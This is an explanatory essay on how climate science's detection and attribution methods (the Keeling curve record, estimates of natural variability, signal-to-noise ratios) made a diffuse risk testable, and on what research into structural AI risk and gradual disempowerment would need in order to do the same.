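# Detection and attribution: how climate science made a diffuse risk testable, and what structural AI risk research would need to do the same

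## What detection and attribution mean, and why slow risks are hard to test

Detection and attribution is the branch of climate science that studies whether an observed change exceeds the climate's own variability and, if so, what caused it. Its main findings appear in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The field developed because the planet also warms and cools by itself, so a run of warm years proves little about greenhouse gases, and nobody can rerun the twentieth century without them.

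Some researchers now similarly argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could slowly weaken people's control over the economy, culture and the state without any single disaster. Climate scientists spent decades working out what evidence is needed to support this kind of claim.

### What makes a risk diffuse

A diffuse risk is hard to test because the change is slow, has many possible causes, and happens only once. Researchers can't examine broken parts, as engineers can after a bridge collapses, or run a controlled experiment, as a company can by giving a drug to half of a group of patients and a placebo to the rest.

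The greenhouse problem had all of these features in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. Wigley and Barnett's chapter, *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, put the warming of the previous century at 0.3 to 0.6°C. It also cited simulations in which the ocean turned random weather disturbances into trends of up to 0.3°C per century without any outside influence. Chance alone could therefore have produced warming at the low end of the observed range.

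Volcanic eruptions, changes in the sun and other pollutants could have produced trends of similar size. Wigley and Barnett calculated how this affected estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the factors other than greenhouse gases had cancelled out over the century, the temperature record implied a sensitivity of 1 to 2°C. If they had warmed the planet on balance, the figure fell below 1°C. If they had cooled it, the figure could exceed 4°C, so the same record was consistent with both a mild problem and a severe one.

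In *Detection of Climate Change and Attribution of Causes*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2001 report, Mitchell, Karoly and colleagues accepted that strictly proving cause and effect would require varying each suspected influence on the real climate and observing the result. That is impossible with only one Earth, so they set out a statistical substitute.

### Signal, noise and baseline

The substitute treats the climate as a faint message on a crackling line. The *signal* is the change that a theory predicts from a given cause, and the *noise* is the variation that would occur anyway. In most climate studies the noise is *internal variability*, meaning changes that the system produces by itself, such as the El Niño warming of the Pacific every few years. A *forcing* is an outside influence on the climate. It can be natural, like volcanic dust, or human, like greenhouse gases. (Wigley and Barnett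 used "noise" more broadly, for every variation that the enhanced greenhouse effect had not caused, eruptions included. Later work usually treats eruptions as a rival cause to test, and that is the usage here.)

The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the size of the expected signal divided by the typical size of the noise. If a region's temperature typically differs from its average by 0.5°C in any one year, a warming of 0.5°C has a ratio of 1 and a warming of 1°C has a ratio of 2. *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, defines a signal as having "emerged" when the ratio passes a chosen threshold, such as 1 or 2. It recommends stating the threshold each time, since "emerged" means little without one.

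An *indicator* is a quantity, such as global mean temperature, that people measure repeatedly in the same way because it should change if a theory is right. A *baseline* is a record or estimate of how that quantity behaved before the suspected cause was present, though few real baselines are entirely free of that cause's influence. The IPCC uses the years 1850 to 1900 to represent the pre-industrial climate, largely because observing networks with near-global reach date from then. But carbon dioxide had already risen from about 278 parts per million in 1750 to about 285 in 1850. A baseline that starts late is still usable if researchers estimate what it leaves out, and the IPCC estimated that this one leaves out between 0 and 0.2°C of human-caused warming.

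### The 2001 definitions

Mitchell and colleagues defined detection as showing that an observed change differs statistically from what natural internal variability can explain. The 2021 report gives the example of a probability below 10% that internal variability alone would produce the change. This definition doesn't require identifying the cause. In 1990, by contrast, Wigley and Barnett did not consider a change detected until at least part of it had been traced to greenhouse gases. Separating detection from attribution allowed scientists to report an unusual change before they agreed on its cause.

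Attribution requires more. Within a margin of error fixed in advance, analysts have to show three things about the changes they observe:

- internal variability alone probably did not produce them;
- they are consistent with the response that models predict for the proposed mix of human and natural forcings; and
- they do not fit any rival explanation that makes physical sense but leaves out an important part of that mix.

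Consistency is the easiest of these to achieve, and on its own it is weak evidence. In 1990, Wigley and Barnett found that the observed warming broadly agreed with the models, but they declined to attribute it to greenhouse gases because a warmer globe has many possible causes. They wanted agreement on something more specific, such as a pattern of change across regions and heights in the atmosphere that only greenhouse gases would produce.

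Mitchell and colleagues wrote that no finite amount of data can distinguish between all conceivable explanations, so in practice researchers test the ones with some physical basis. They called attribution "inherently open-ended" because nobody can know which rival explanations people will later propose and find plausible. Doubt shrinks as rival explanations fail, they argued, but it never reaches zero. They found that the known forcings were sufficient to explain 140 years of observations, but cautioned that other influences could still have contributed.

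Critics who demand that structural AI risk research rule out every possible alternative explanation are setting a higher standard than climate science met. But physics keeps the list of things that can heat a planet fairly short, and nothing comparable limits what can change a labour market or a parliament.

### How the IPCC's conclusion changed

With these rules in place, the IPCC's verdict on human influence changed greatly over thirty years. McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, collected each report's headline wording and the probabilities the IPCC attaches to its terms. The table below paraphrases that wording, except for 1990. The headline McSweeney gives for that year is only that humankind is *capable* of warming the planet, so the entry comes from Wigley and Barnett's chapter.

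| Report | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Attributing all or most of the warming to the greenhouse effect is not yet possible | None stated |
| 1995 | The evidence, on balance, points to a discernible human influence | No probability stated |
| 2001 | Rising greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Likely (at least 66%) |
| 2007 | Human greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | Very likely (at least 90%) |
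| 2013 | Human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century | Extremely likely (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Unequivocal (a statement of fact) |

The rows do not all measure confidence in the same claim. In 2013 the IPCC made a claim about the *dominant* cause of warming. The 2021 headline is firmer but claims less, because it states that people have warmed the planet without giving their share of the warming. The word "unequivocal" had already appeared in 2007, but Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused warming* (2021) points out that it then described the warming, not its human cause. The wording is also partly political, since governments approve these summaries line by line. McSweeney reports that Luxembourg's delegates proposed "unequivocal" in 2021 and that Saudi Arabia,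 China and India at first opposed it.

The evidence underneath did change, and it changed in places that scientists had marked out beforehand. Wigley and Barnett gave four reasons for withholding attribution in 1990:

- Researchers had a poor grasp of natural variability over periods of 10 to 100 years.
- Models were unreliable at regional scale, so the expected pattern was blurred.
- Nobody had yet run a full model of ocean and atmosphere with the actual history of greenhouse gas increases.
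- Instrumental records were short and uncertain.

By 1995 modellers had run simulations lasting several centuries with no change in forcing, which let them examine internal variability properly for the first time. They had also begun to include sulphate pollution, which cools the climate, and to compare patterns as well as averages. By 2001 they had a longer record and simulations of how the climate responds to the sun and volcanoes. Mitchell and colleagues also reported that internal variability did not explain the recent warming, even when analysts doubled the size of the simulated variability.

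Wigley and Barnett also estimated roughly when the signal would be detected. They reasoned that a total warming of 1°C since the late nineteenth century would leave no credible explanation except a greenhouse effect about as strong as the models predicted. They expected the world to reach that level between 2002 and 2047, depending on emissions and climate sensitivity, and thought better methods would detect the signal sooner. The decade from 2011 to 2020 was 1.09°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. Wigley and Barnett also said that failing to detect the signal in 1990 did not show the theory was wrong, and the same applies to any slow risk in its early years.

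### Structural AI risk and gradual disempowerment

*Structural AI risk* is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single accident or misuse to blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for the idea because they thought the usual division into accidents and misuse covers only the last step in a causal chain. They give the example of European railways before 1914, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and, on one disputed reading, helped to bring on a world war, although the trains ran as intended. AI could create a similar risk by making missile submarines easier to track. A state that fears for its deterrent might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it can be more useful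 to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important "would have vague boundaries".

*Gradual disempowerment* is the thesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. This loss is a clear example of a structural risk, because it could result from many separate decisions that each look sensible to the person making them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the paper that set out the thesis, suggests measuring it with indicators such as AI's share of national output. The paper also acknowledges that, for many of the social systems concerned, researchers lack "external reference points" for judging how well those systems are aligned, which means they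 lack a baseline in the sense used above.

Critics complain that claims about AI catastrophe are too vague to be proved wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on AI killing everyone. Barnett and his colleagues have a stake in the argument, since they say critics accuse their work of endangering the world. But the complaint arguably fits a different thesis, gradual disempowerment, better. A prediction of sudden catastrophe is at least about a specific event. Someone who predicts a slow loss of influence can reply, if wages hold up, that the loss is happening in culture or has not started yet. The greenhouse theory was also unconfirmed in 1990, but its supporters had committed themselves to an amount of warming, some features of its pattern and a range of dates. People who worry about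 AI could do the same, though they have no equivalent of atmospheric physics from which to derive the numbers.

No preprint since mid-2024 appears to apply detection and attribution to structural AI risk, so this comparison has no published model to follow. In the nearest work, *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) grades company reports by how directly they link AI to a category of risk, from 1 for a hint to 3 for explicit causal language. This is "attribution" in a different sense, since it records what companies write about causes without testing whether they are right. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer. It tracks signs of disempowerment in people's conversations with AI, including cases where users seem to have adopted distorted beliefs, which rose markedly from June 2025. To count as detection, it would also need an estimate of how much these numbers change for other reasons, such as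 a change in who uses the system or what they use it for.

There is some precedent for taking the method outside physics. The IPCC authors describe studies that attribute changes in crop yields, deaths from heat and even economic inequality to the climate. Farming technology and populations would have changed in any case, so analysts in these studies often have to estimate a baseline that moves. The authors also put one step ahead of all the others, which is to say without ambiguity which change one means to attribute to which cause. After that, a test needs the following, in roughly the order in which an analyst would need them:

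1. **A record.** Somebody has to measure an indicator in the same way for a long time, preferably from before the cause took hold, as scientists have done for carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii.
2. **A noise estimate.** This gives the range of change to expect if the suspected cause were absent.
3. **A predicted pattern.** The theory has to specify where, when and in which quantities the change should appear, in enough detail that other causes would leave a different pattern.
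4. **Rival causes.** Each serious alternative needs its own prediction, so that the data can count against it.
5. **A counterfactual.** This is an estimate of what would have happened without the suspected cause. Climate scientists get theirs by running a model of the planet with the human forcings removed, and nobody has a model of society that is nearly as good.

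## Keeping a record: carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

Climate science had its clearest early success with the first item on that list, a record. In March 1958 Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began measuring carbon dioxide at an observatory on Mauna Loa. The first day's reading was 313 parts per million (ppm), or 313 molecules of carbon dioxide per million molecules of air. The average for August 2026 was 427.55 ppm, according to Kalau's *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide* (2026). The graph of these measurements is called the Keeling curve.

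Keeling wanted to know how much the level of carbon dioxide in clean air varied. The statistical tests that later relied on the answer did not exist yet.

### How Keeling measured clean air

Before Keeling, measurements of carbon dioxide varied so much from place to place and day to day that they could not describe the whole planet. In the 1950s, as a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology, Keeling needed air measurements for a project on carbon in river water. Other chemists mostly used liquid reagents, but Keeling froze the carbon dioxide out of an air sample and measured its pressure in a container of known volume, which was far more accurate. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons* recounts that he almost always measured 310 ppm away from forests and cities. Much of the earlier variation had come from poor methods and local sources of the gas.

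The site on Mauna Loa suited this kind of measurement. It stands 3,397 metres above sea level on a mountain with little vegetation around it. NOAA's *Mauna Loa Baseline Observatory* explains that it usually sits above a temperature inversion, a boundary in the atmosphere that holds the more polluted air below. (NOAA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is the US agency that runs the observatory.)

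Keeling installed an analyser that continuously drew in air and measured how much infrared light the air absorbed, since carbon dioxide absorbs certain wavelengths. The readings of such an instrument drift, and a slow drift would look like a slow trend in carbon dioxide. Operators therefore regularly switch the analyser from outside air to *reference gases*, cylinders of air whose carbon dioxide content they know from the slower pressure method, and correct the readings to match. This puts readings from 1958 and 2026 on the same scale, even though the original analyser is no longer in use.

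The last choice was which readings to discard. Mauna Loa is an active volcano that gives off carbon dioxide, and on some afternoons air drifts up from the vegetation below, so analysts screen the hourly data and remove readings that spike or fluctuate. A researcher who is free to drop inconvenient readings can produce almost any trend, but the Mauna Loa rule mainly selects steady readings, whether the level is high or low. Outside checks also support the rule. Kalau reports that the screened data agree with a separate Scripps sampling programme to within a few hundredths of a ppm on average, and that stations from the Arctic to the South Pole show the same climb.

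### Continuous measurement or a survey every ten years

Keeling had two backers with different plans. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested measuring carbon dioxide continuously at the Bureau's new station on Mauna Loa. Roger Revelle, who brought Keeling to Scripps, preferred large surveys of the air and ocean, repeated every decade or so. Keeling took the job with Revelle, stayed in close touch with Wexler and got the instrument for continuous measurements.

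Revelle's plan was reasonable, but the yearly cycle of carbon dioxide could have distorted its results. A survey covers many places, including the ocean, whereas a single station might be unusual, and good instruments would have detected the rise of about 8 or 9 ppm in the first ten years. But plants in the northern hemisphere take in carbon dioxide as they grow and release it as they decay, so in 1959 the monthly average at Mauna Loa fell from about 318 ppm in May to about 313 in October. A team that visited in May and came back ten years later in October would have found less than half of the true rise. A careful team would return in the same month, but scientists needed frequent measurements to establish the size and timing of the cycle.

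With so few data points, critics could also have asked whether the later instruments matched the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation. The Scripps CO2 Program makes this argument to defend its own record, but the arithmetic supports it.

The same arithmetic explains why Keeling could see the rise within about two years. The seasonal cycle is several times larger than the annual rise, but it repeats so regularly that analysts can remove it, either by averaging whole years or by comparing each month with the same month a year earlier. Without it, monthly values scatter around the trend by only a few tenths of a ppm. The annual averages for 1959, 1960 and 1961 were about 316.0, 316.9 and 317.6 ppm. If the scatter is 0.3 ppm, the first year's rise of 0.9 ppm has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, and the two-year rise of 1.6 ppm has a ratio above 5. Some year-to-year noise remains.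 For example, the Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027* predicts that a strong El Niño will push that year's increase towards record levels.

Two years of data showed that carbon dioxide was rising but were too few to measure the rate reliably. In 1960 Keeling reported an increase of about 1.3 ppm a year at the South Pole, where the seasonal cycle is weak and a trend is easier to see. That was close to the 1.4 ppm he expected if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air. The match was partly luck. More years of data showed a slower rise, because the ocean and plants were absorbing a large share of the emissions.

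### Where the extra carbon dioxide came from

The curve alone doesn't show where the added carbon dioxide came from. Plants and the ocean exchange far more carbon dioxide with the air each year than people emit, so a small imbalance in those exchanges could in principle have caused the rise.

One way to check is to compare the curve with fossil-fuel emissions. Governments and companies record how much coal, oil and gas people burn, which gives a fairly good estimate of those emissions. The Scripps CO2 Program finds that the curve fits a simple rule in which 57% of them stay in the air. Its researchers chose 57% to make the two ends of the record match, so the match at the ends is not evidence for the rule. The shape in between is better evidence, because it bends upwards as emissions do. This evidence is still only moderately strong, since many other things also grew at an increasing rate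 after 1958.

Comparing the totals gives stronger evidence. People have emitted more carbon dioxide than the air has gained, so nature as a whole must have absorbed the difference and cannot be the net source of the increase. In the same way, if someone pays $100 into an account and the balance rises by $57, the other transactions must have taken out $43 overall.

Chemistry provides a separate check. Burning fuel uses up oxygen, while carbon dioxide from a volcano or the ocean arrives without any such loss. Ralph Keeling, Charles's son, began measuring atmospheric oxygen in 1989 and found that it is falling. The two records together also show where the missing emissions went. Oceans and plants each absorb roughly a quarter of what people emit, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, and about half stays in the air. (The 57% is a share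 of fossil-fuel emissions only, so the two figures need not match.)

The carbon atoms themselves carry information too. Carbon comes in several *isotopes*, versions of the atom with different masses. Plants take up slightly less carbon-13 than the air contains, so plants and the fuels that formed from them are both low in it. Carbon-14 is radioactive and half of it decays in about 5,700 years, so fuels that are millions of years old have none left. Each possible source of carbon dioxide would therefore change the air in its own way:

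| Main source of the rise | Oxygen | Share of carbon-13 | Share of carbon-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Recently living plants | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| The ocean | No matching fall | Little change | Falls slightly |
| Volcanoes | No matching fall | Little change | Falls |

Scientists have observed all three falls, and only fossil fuels account for them together. Nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s added a lot of carbon-14 to the air, so the carbon-14 evidence unaffected by the tests comes from earlier decades, which scientists can study in tree rings. Fossil fuels are the main cause of the rise in carbon dioxide since 1958, though forest clearing has also added some.

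This attribution was easier than attributing warming because carbon dioxide has few possible sources, each source has its own chemistry, and people keep records of the fuel they burn.

### A record of the cause

The Keeling curve measures carbon dioxide, a cause of warming, but not temperature. Someone who accepts all of its data can still ask whether the planet has warmed, by how much, and whether carbon dioxide is responsible.

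Physics gave good reason to expect carbon dioxide to affect the Earth's temperature. Viste (2026), in *Counting his years in CO2*, notes that the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius showed this in 1896, though he thought industry would need hundreds or thousands of years to make a noticeable difference. By the early 1970s the Mauna Loa curve had helped launch a research programme on how rising carbon dioxide would affect the climate. But in 1990, after 32 years of excellent carbon dioxide data, Wigley and Barnett still would not attribute the observed warming to greenhouse gases. Temperature varies much more on its own than carbon dioxide does, and a better carbon dioxide record could not solve that problem.

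People can easily confuse a record of a cause with a record of its effect when the cause is easier to measure. For example, a count of firms that use AI records a possible cause of disempowerment, but it does not show whether anyone has lost influence.

Even so, later tests needed a record of the cause. The model runs that Wigley and Barnett still lacked in 1990 depend on knowing how greenhouse gas concentrations rose. For carbon dioxide since 1958, modellers get that history from Keeling's measurements and those of the stations that followed.

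### Funding crises and eruptions

The record has nearly ended several times, more often because of funding problems than lava flows. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) describes how federal cuts to the Weather Bureau in 1963 threatened work at the observatory. In 1964 the measurements stopped for several months, and they might have ended for good if Keeling had not pushed hard to restart them.

In the 1970s and 1980s, officials at NOAA and the National Science Foundation tried to move all carbon dioxide monitoring to NOAA. The Department of Energy rescued the Scripps programme, but its funding remained insecure. At one point the programme had to make two discoveries a year from its data. Such a requirement suits an ordinary research project, but a monitoring programme is useful mainly because it repeats the same measurement for decades, including years when nothing surprising happens.

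Ralph Keeling took over after his father's death in 2005 and had similar problems. In 2013 he was running the carbon dioxide programme on about $350,000 a year, half its earlier budget, and Scripps was asking for donations on Twitter. Scientific American reported that he had spent years moving between grants designed for short projects. NOAA had its own network, but one of its directors said it could not simply absorb the Scripps stations, because the two networks were meant to be independent.

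The volcano has also caused gaps. An eruption in 1984 cut the power and stopped readings for about five weeks. On 28 November 2022 lava buried about 6,000 feet (1.8 kilometres) of the access road and destroyed the power lines. Ten days later staff had two carbon dioxide systems running on Mauna Kea, a dormant volcano nearby. In mid-2023 NOAA and Scripps resumed measuring at Mauna Loa using solar panels and batteries. A temporary road opened on 26 March 2026, and by May 62 of the observatory's 91 daily measurement programmes were active, according to the NOAA release in Big Island Video News' *Mauna Loa Observatory Road Restored 3 Years After Lava Flow* (2026). NOAA has no date yet for restoring mains power.

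By then the observatory also risked losing its funding. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a budget with no money for NOAA's climate research, which would have closed the observatory. Congress refused and kept NOAA's research office, but the administration proposed the cuts again for the 2027 financial year. Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* reports that the new request would end funding for Mauna Loa and the rest of the monitoring network. The same month, April 2026, a separate pause in grant money sent staff home from the Colorado laboratory that analyses the network's air samples. They returned after the government released the funds on 16 April.

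Congress again looks unlikely to agree to the closure. A House committee has approved a bill that would keep the research office but cut its funding by 2%, and in the accompanying report the committee tells NOAA not to close its laboratories (Congressional Research Service, *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*, 2026). A Senate draft from November would also keep the office (Gerard, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather*, 2026). Neither is law yet, and the deadline for a deal is 11 December 2026 (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026).

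In early December 2026 the observatory is open and taking measurements, partly on solar power, but its budget for the year is not settled. The Scripps measurements there have some protection because Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, now provides most of their funding. But NOAA still runs the site, as Monroe confirms in *The Keeling Curve*, so private money for the instrument would not by itself keep the building open.

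### Why later researchers could use the record

Keeling could not have known how people would later use the data. In the 1990s he used them to show that land or ocean in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics was absorbing more carbon dioxide than expected, and that the northern growing season had become longer. The second finding came from changes in the yearly cycle. Anyone interested only in the long-term rise would have averaged these out, and a survey every ten years would have missed them. Keeping more detail than the first question needs takes little extra effort and can make later questions answerable.

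The reference gases mattered just as much, because they tied each reading to a physical quantity that others could measure by other means. This let scientists join the Mauna Loa data to measurements of much older air from bubbles in polar ice. Over the past 400,000 years, the ice shows about 200 ppm during ice ages and about 280 ppm in the warm periods between them. Keeling started long after people had begun burning coal, so his record lacked a clean baseline, which the ice supplied. Few quantities leave such a convenient natural archive, so for most, the early years are lost if nobody measures them at the time.

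The gaps did comparatively little damage. Scripps and NOAA published the dates, and because the scale was the same before and after each gap, analysts could see that the curve resumed where they expected. An unrecorded change of instrument would have been much worse, since it could create a false step in the data without leaving a gap. Having two teams measure the same air at the same place is a good defence against such errors, which is why Charles Keeling argued for keeping both programmes even after NOAA's had grown much larger than his own.

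## Estimating how much would change anyway

By the 1970s scientists knew that carbon dioxide was rising and that it should warm the planet. To find out whether it had already done so, they needed to know how much the temperature would have changed anyway. Thermometer records showed year-to-year variation well enough, but were much less informative about variation from one half-century to the next, which matters more for detecting a slow warming.

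### How random weather becomes a slow trend

Researchers studying past climate swings often looked for an outside cause, such as a change in the sun or dust from volcanoes. The simple climate models of the time encouraged this because they averaged out the weather, so their climate usually settled into a steady state unless something outside it changed.

In *Stochastic climate models, Part I* (1976), the German physicist Klaus Hasselmann added weather back into climate models. He divided the climate system into the atmosphere, which changes within days, and the ocean, ice sheets and vegetation, which take months, years or longer to respond. These slower parts accumulate the effects of random changes in the weather.

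Hasselmann compared this to Brownian motion, the jittering of a speck of pollen in water. Water molecules give the speck tiny, random knocks that never cancel exactly, so it drifts. Suppose the weather randomly warms or cools a patch of ocean by 0.1°C each month, and the water keeps every change. After 100 months the patch will typically be about 1°C from its starting temperature, because the typical distance grows with the square root of time (0.1 × √100 = 1). After 400 months it will be about 2°C away. A thermometer would show a trend even though nothing outside the system had changed.

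The real ocean does not drift forever, because a warm patch loses heat faster than a cool one. Hasselmann's model needed a stabilising feedback of this kind. Without it, the model predicted that ice cover would change by ice-age amounts within about a century. In its simplest form, the version with feedback makes each year's departure from normal a fraction of last year's plus a new random push:

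departure this year = r × departure last year + new push

Here r is the correlation between one year and the next. If r is 0, the years are independent, and if r is 1, the temperature drifts without limit. When r is between 0 and 1, the temperature stays within a range but can spend a long time on one side of normal.

A year later, Frankignoul and Hasselmann (1977), in *Stochastic climate models, Part II*, applied the idea to the sea surface. They found that short-lived weather could explain large, long-lasting patches of warm or cold water. Climate scientists call the weather's contribution "white" noise, because it is equally strong on all timescales, and the ocean's response "red", because the slow variations are the largest.

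Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper later showed what this could do over a century. They ran a simple ocean model for 100,000 years, giving it only random yearly heating and cooling, sized to reproduce the year-to-year variation in the real record. Most 100-year stretches had no striking trend, but a significant fraction did. The trends of up to 0.3°C that Wigley and Barnett reported in 1990 came from this simulation. Someone with only the thermometer record from one of the centuries with a striking trend would probably have looked for a cause.

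### Why 100 years of data can be worth 25

Persistence also means that a record contains less information than its length suggests. If a warm year makes the next year likely to be warm, the second reading partly repeats the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent values that would pin down the average equally well. For noise of the simple kind above, n annual values have an effective sample size of about

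n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

With a year-to-year correlation of 0.6, 100 annual values are worth 100 × 0.4 / 1.6 = 25 independent ones.

The formula comes from adding up the correlations between years. Neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.6, years two apart 0.36, years three apart 0.216, and so on, for a total of 1.5. Each year is correlated with the years both before and after it, so the total counts twice, and the variance of the average is 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 times what it would be for independent years. The record therefore gives a quarter of the information about the average that the same number of independent years would give.

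Correlation between successive years can change whether a warm century counts as unusual. Suppose a typical year differs from the long-run average by 0.2°C. If the years were independent, the average of a century would have a standard error of 0.02°C, and a century 0.05°C warmer than normal would be unusual, at 2.5 standard errors above normal. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.6, the standard error is 0.04°C, and the same century is only 1.25 standard errors above normal, which is not unusual.

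Taking readings more often adds little information, because readings a month apart are even more correlated than readings a year apart. Only a longer record adds much. The formula also overstates how much independent information a climate record contains, because it assumes that the correlation fades quickly, whereas the deep ocean responds over centuries. Analysts also have to estimate the correlation r from the same short record, in which a real warming trend would also make neighbouring years look alike.

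Many social statistics persist in the same way. If annual figures for trust in parliament had a correlation of 0.6 from one year to the next, twenty years of surveys would be worth about five independent ones. A researcher who treated all twenty as independent would far too often find effects of AI, or of anything else, that did not exist.

### Early forecasts of when warming would show

Around 1980 several groups compared the warming that models predicted with the variation in temperature records. Madden and Ramanathan (1980), in *Detecting Climate Change due to Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, looked at temperatures at 60° north. By their calculation the predicted warming should already have been detectable, but it was not. They suggested that the ocean might be delaying it by more than a decade, or that something else was cooling the planet. After allowing for the delay and for uncertainty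 in the models, they extended the period in which warming should appear to 2000.

Giving a date made the theory testable, but an unidentified cooling influence could have explained away almost any failure. Madden and Ramanathan therefore recommended looking for the effects of carbon dioxide in several variables at once, so that hidden cooling would be less likely to mislead people.

Wigley and Jones (1981), in *Detecting CO2-induced climatic change*, also found no detectable effect. They calculated the signal-to-noise ratio for different regions and seasons. It was highest for summer or annual surface temperatures averaged over the northern hemisphere or the middle latitudes. They gave no date for detection in their summary, but thought it might take longer because the warming of the early twentieth century, when emissions were still small, had a similar regional and seasonal pattern to the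 one expected from carbon dioxide.

*Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (Hansen, Johnson and colleagues, 1981) put warming over the previous century at 0.4°C, found it consistent with the calculated greenhouse effect, and expected the signal to emerge from natural variability by the end of the twentieth century. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982) was more cautious, concluding that nobody had unequivocally identified greenhouse warming, partly because instrument records were too short to establish how much the climate varied naturally.

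The forecasts that pointed to 2000 agreed well with the IPCC's conclusions of 1995 and 2001. But researchers could only reach those conclusions with much better estimates of the noise than anyone had in 1980.

### Three sources of noise estimates

Instrument records have the advantage of measuring the real climate. But attribution studies usually deal with changes over 30 to 50 years, and the 140 years of data available in 2001 contained fewer than five separate stretches of that length.

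The record also includes the warming that analysts want to test, so they have to remove it before they can measure the noise. If they subtract a straight line, they also remove some of the slow natural variation, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. If they subtract a model's estimate of the response to outside causes, any error in the estimate remains as extra noise. Mitchell and colleagues did both in the IPCC's 2001 report and treated the second result as a deliberately high estimate of the noise. The more variable climate models came close to that estimate over periods of one to several decades, while some others clearly varied too little.

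Reconstructions of past climate from tree rings, corals, ice cores and layered sediments can give yearly detail for centuries before thermometers. However, these records cover few places, and the dates from different sources are hard to match. Factors other than climate also affect them, as Santer, Mikolajewicz and colleagues (1995) explain in *Ocean variability and its influence on the detectability of greenhouse warming signals*.

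Eruptions and changes in the sun also affected temperatures in earlier centuries, so a reconstruction does not isolate internal variability either. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, these outside causes could account for 41 to 69% of the decade-scale variation in northern hemisphere temperatures. The remaining variation was not significantly different from that in three climate models. Reconstructions have therefore been more useful for checking models than for supplying the noise estimate directly.

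Most of the detailed estimates come from *control runs*, long simulations in which modellers hold every forcing constant. Any variation in a control run is therefore internal, and the simulation covers the whole planet. Computing power was an obstacle early on, and in 1995 Santer and colleagues knew of only one published control run of 1,000 years with a full model of ocean and atmosphere. By 2001 control runs lasted from 300 to about 2,000 years, and in a comparison of three 1,000-year runs, none had a trend as large as the observed warming.

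A chart in the IPCC's 2021 report, *Simulated internal variability of global surface air temperature (GSAT) versus observed changes*, extends the comparison to 45 control runs. It divides them into overlapping 170-year segments and compares the start of each with its end, much as climate scientists compare 1850–1900 with recent decades. The report estimated that internal variability had changed global temperature by between −0.2 and 0.2°C since the late nineteenth century, while observed warming was about 1.1°C.

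A control run measures the model's natural variability, which may differ from the planet's. If the simulated ocean varies too little, an ordinary natural swing in the real one will look unusual. Santer and colleagues compared a 300-year control run with two ocean-only simulations of more than 3,000 years, driven by random weather. Ocean variability differed greatly among the three. Because of this and differences in the predicted signal, estimates of the time needed to detect a change in North Atlantic overturning (the sinking of surface water there) ranged from 35 to 65 years.

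Analysts also need at least two control runs, or two separate parts of a long one. They use one to weight the variables and the other to estimate the margin of error. If they used the same run for both, the weights would fit that run's chance variations, and the noise would seem smaller than it is.

Statistical series and historical records give researchers who study AI's effect on society rough equivalents of the first two sources. They have no equivalent of the control run, because nobody can realistically simulate how an economy without AI would fluctuate over a few thousand years.

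### Doubling the noise, and looking at large areas

Nobody could be sure that the models simulated enough natural variability, so analysts deliberately increased it, and the 2001 conclusion held even when they doubled it. For example, a warming five times the typical natural swing would still be 2.5 times the doubled swing.

A factor of two was a reasonable choice, given what researchers knew about the models' errors. In the three models that detection studies used most, the main patterns of variability in five-year averages differed in size from the observed ones by less than a factor of two. The evidence was weaker for 50-year trends, because the instrument record was too short to check them and two of the models differed by a factor of up to about 2.5. One of the three models varied at least as much as the real climate in all its leading patterns, so studies that used it to estimate noise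 already had some protection against underestimating it. A check on the variation left after subtracting the estimated human effect also found no serious mismatch, though it had limited power to detect one.

The 2001 result applied to large areas. Mitchell and colleagues reported that, in idealised studies, surface temperature changes were detectable only at scales above 5,000 kilometres. Greenhouse warming has the same sign almost everywhere, whereas natural variation warms some places while it cools others, so averaging over a larger area cancels more of the noise than of the signal. If four regions each warm by 0.5°C and each have noise of 0.5°C, each has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. If their noise is independent, their average has noise of only 0.25°C and a ratio of 2. Neighbouring regions usually share some of their weather, so the real gain is smaller, for the same reason that 100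 persistent years provide only as much information as 25 independent ones.

Control runs also limited studies to large scales. Even a 2,000-year run contains only forty separate 50-year periods, far too few to establish how thousands of places vary together. The 5,000-kilometre limit had exceptions. Another study that Mitchell and colleagues describe tested trends from 1949 to 1997 place by place and found that they exceeded one model's internal variability over about half the globe.

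### Whether models get the variability right

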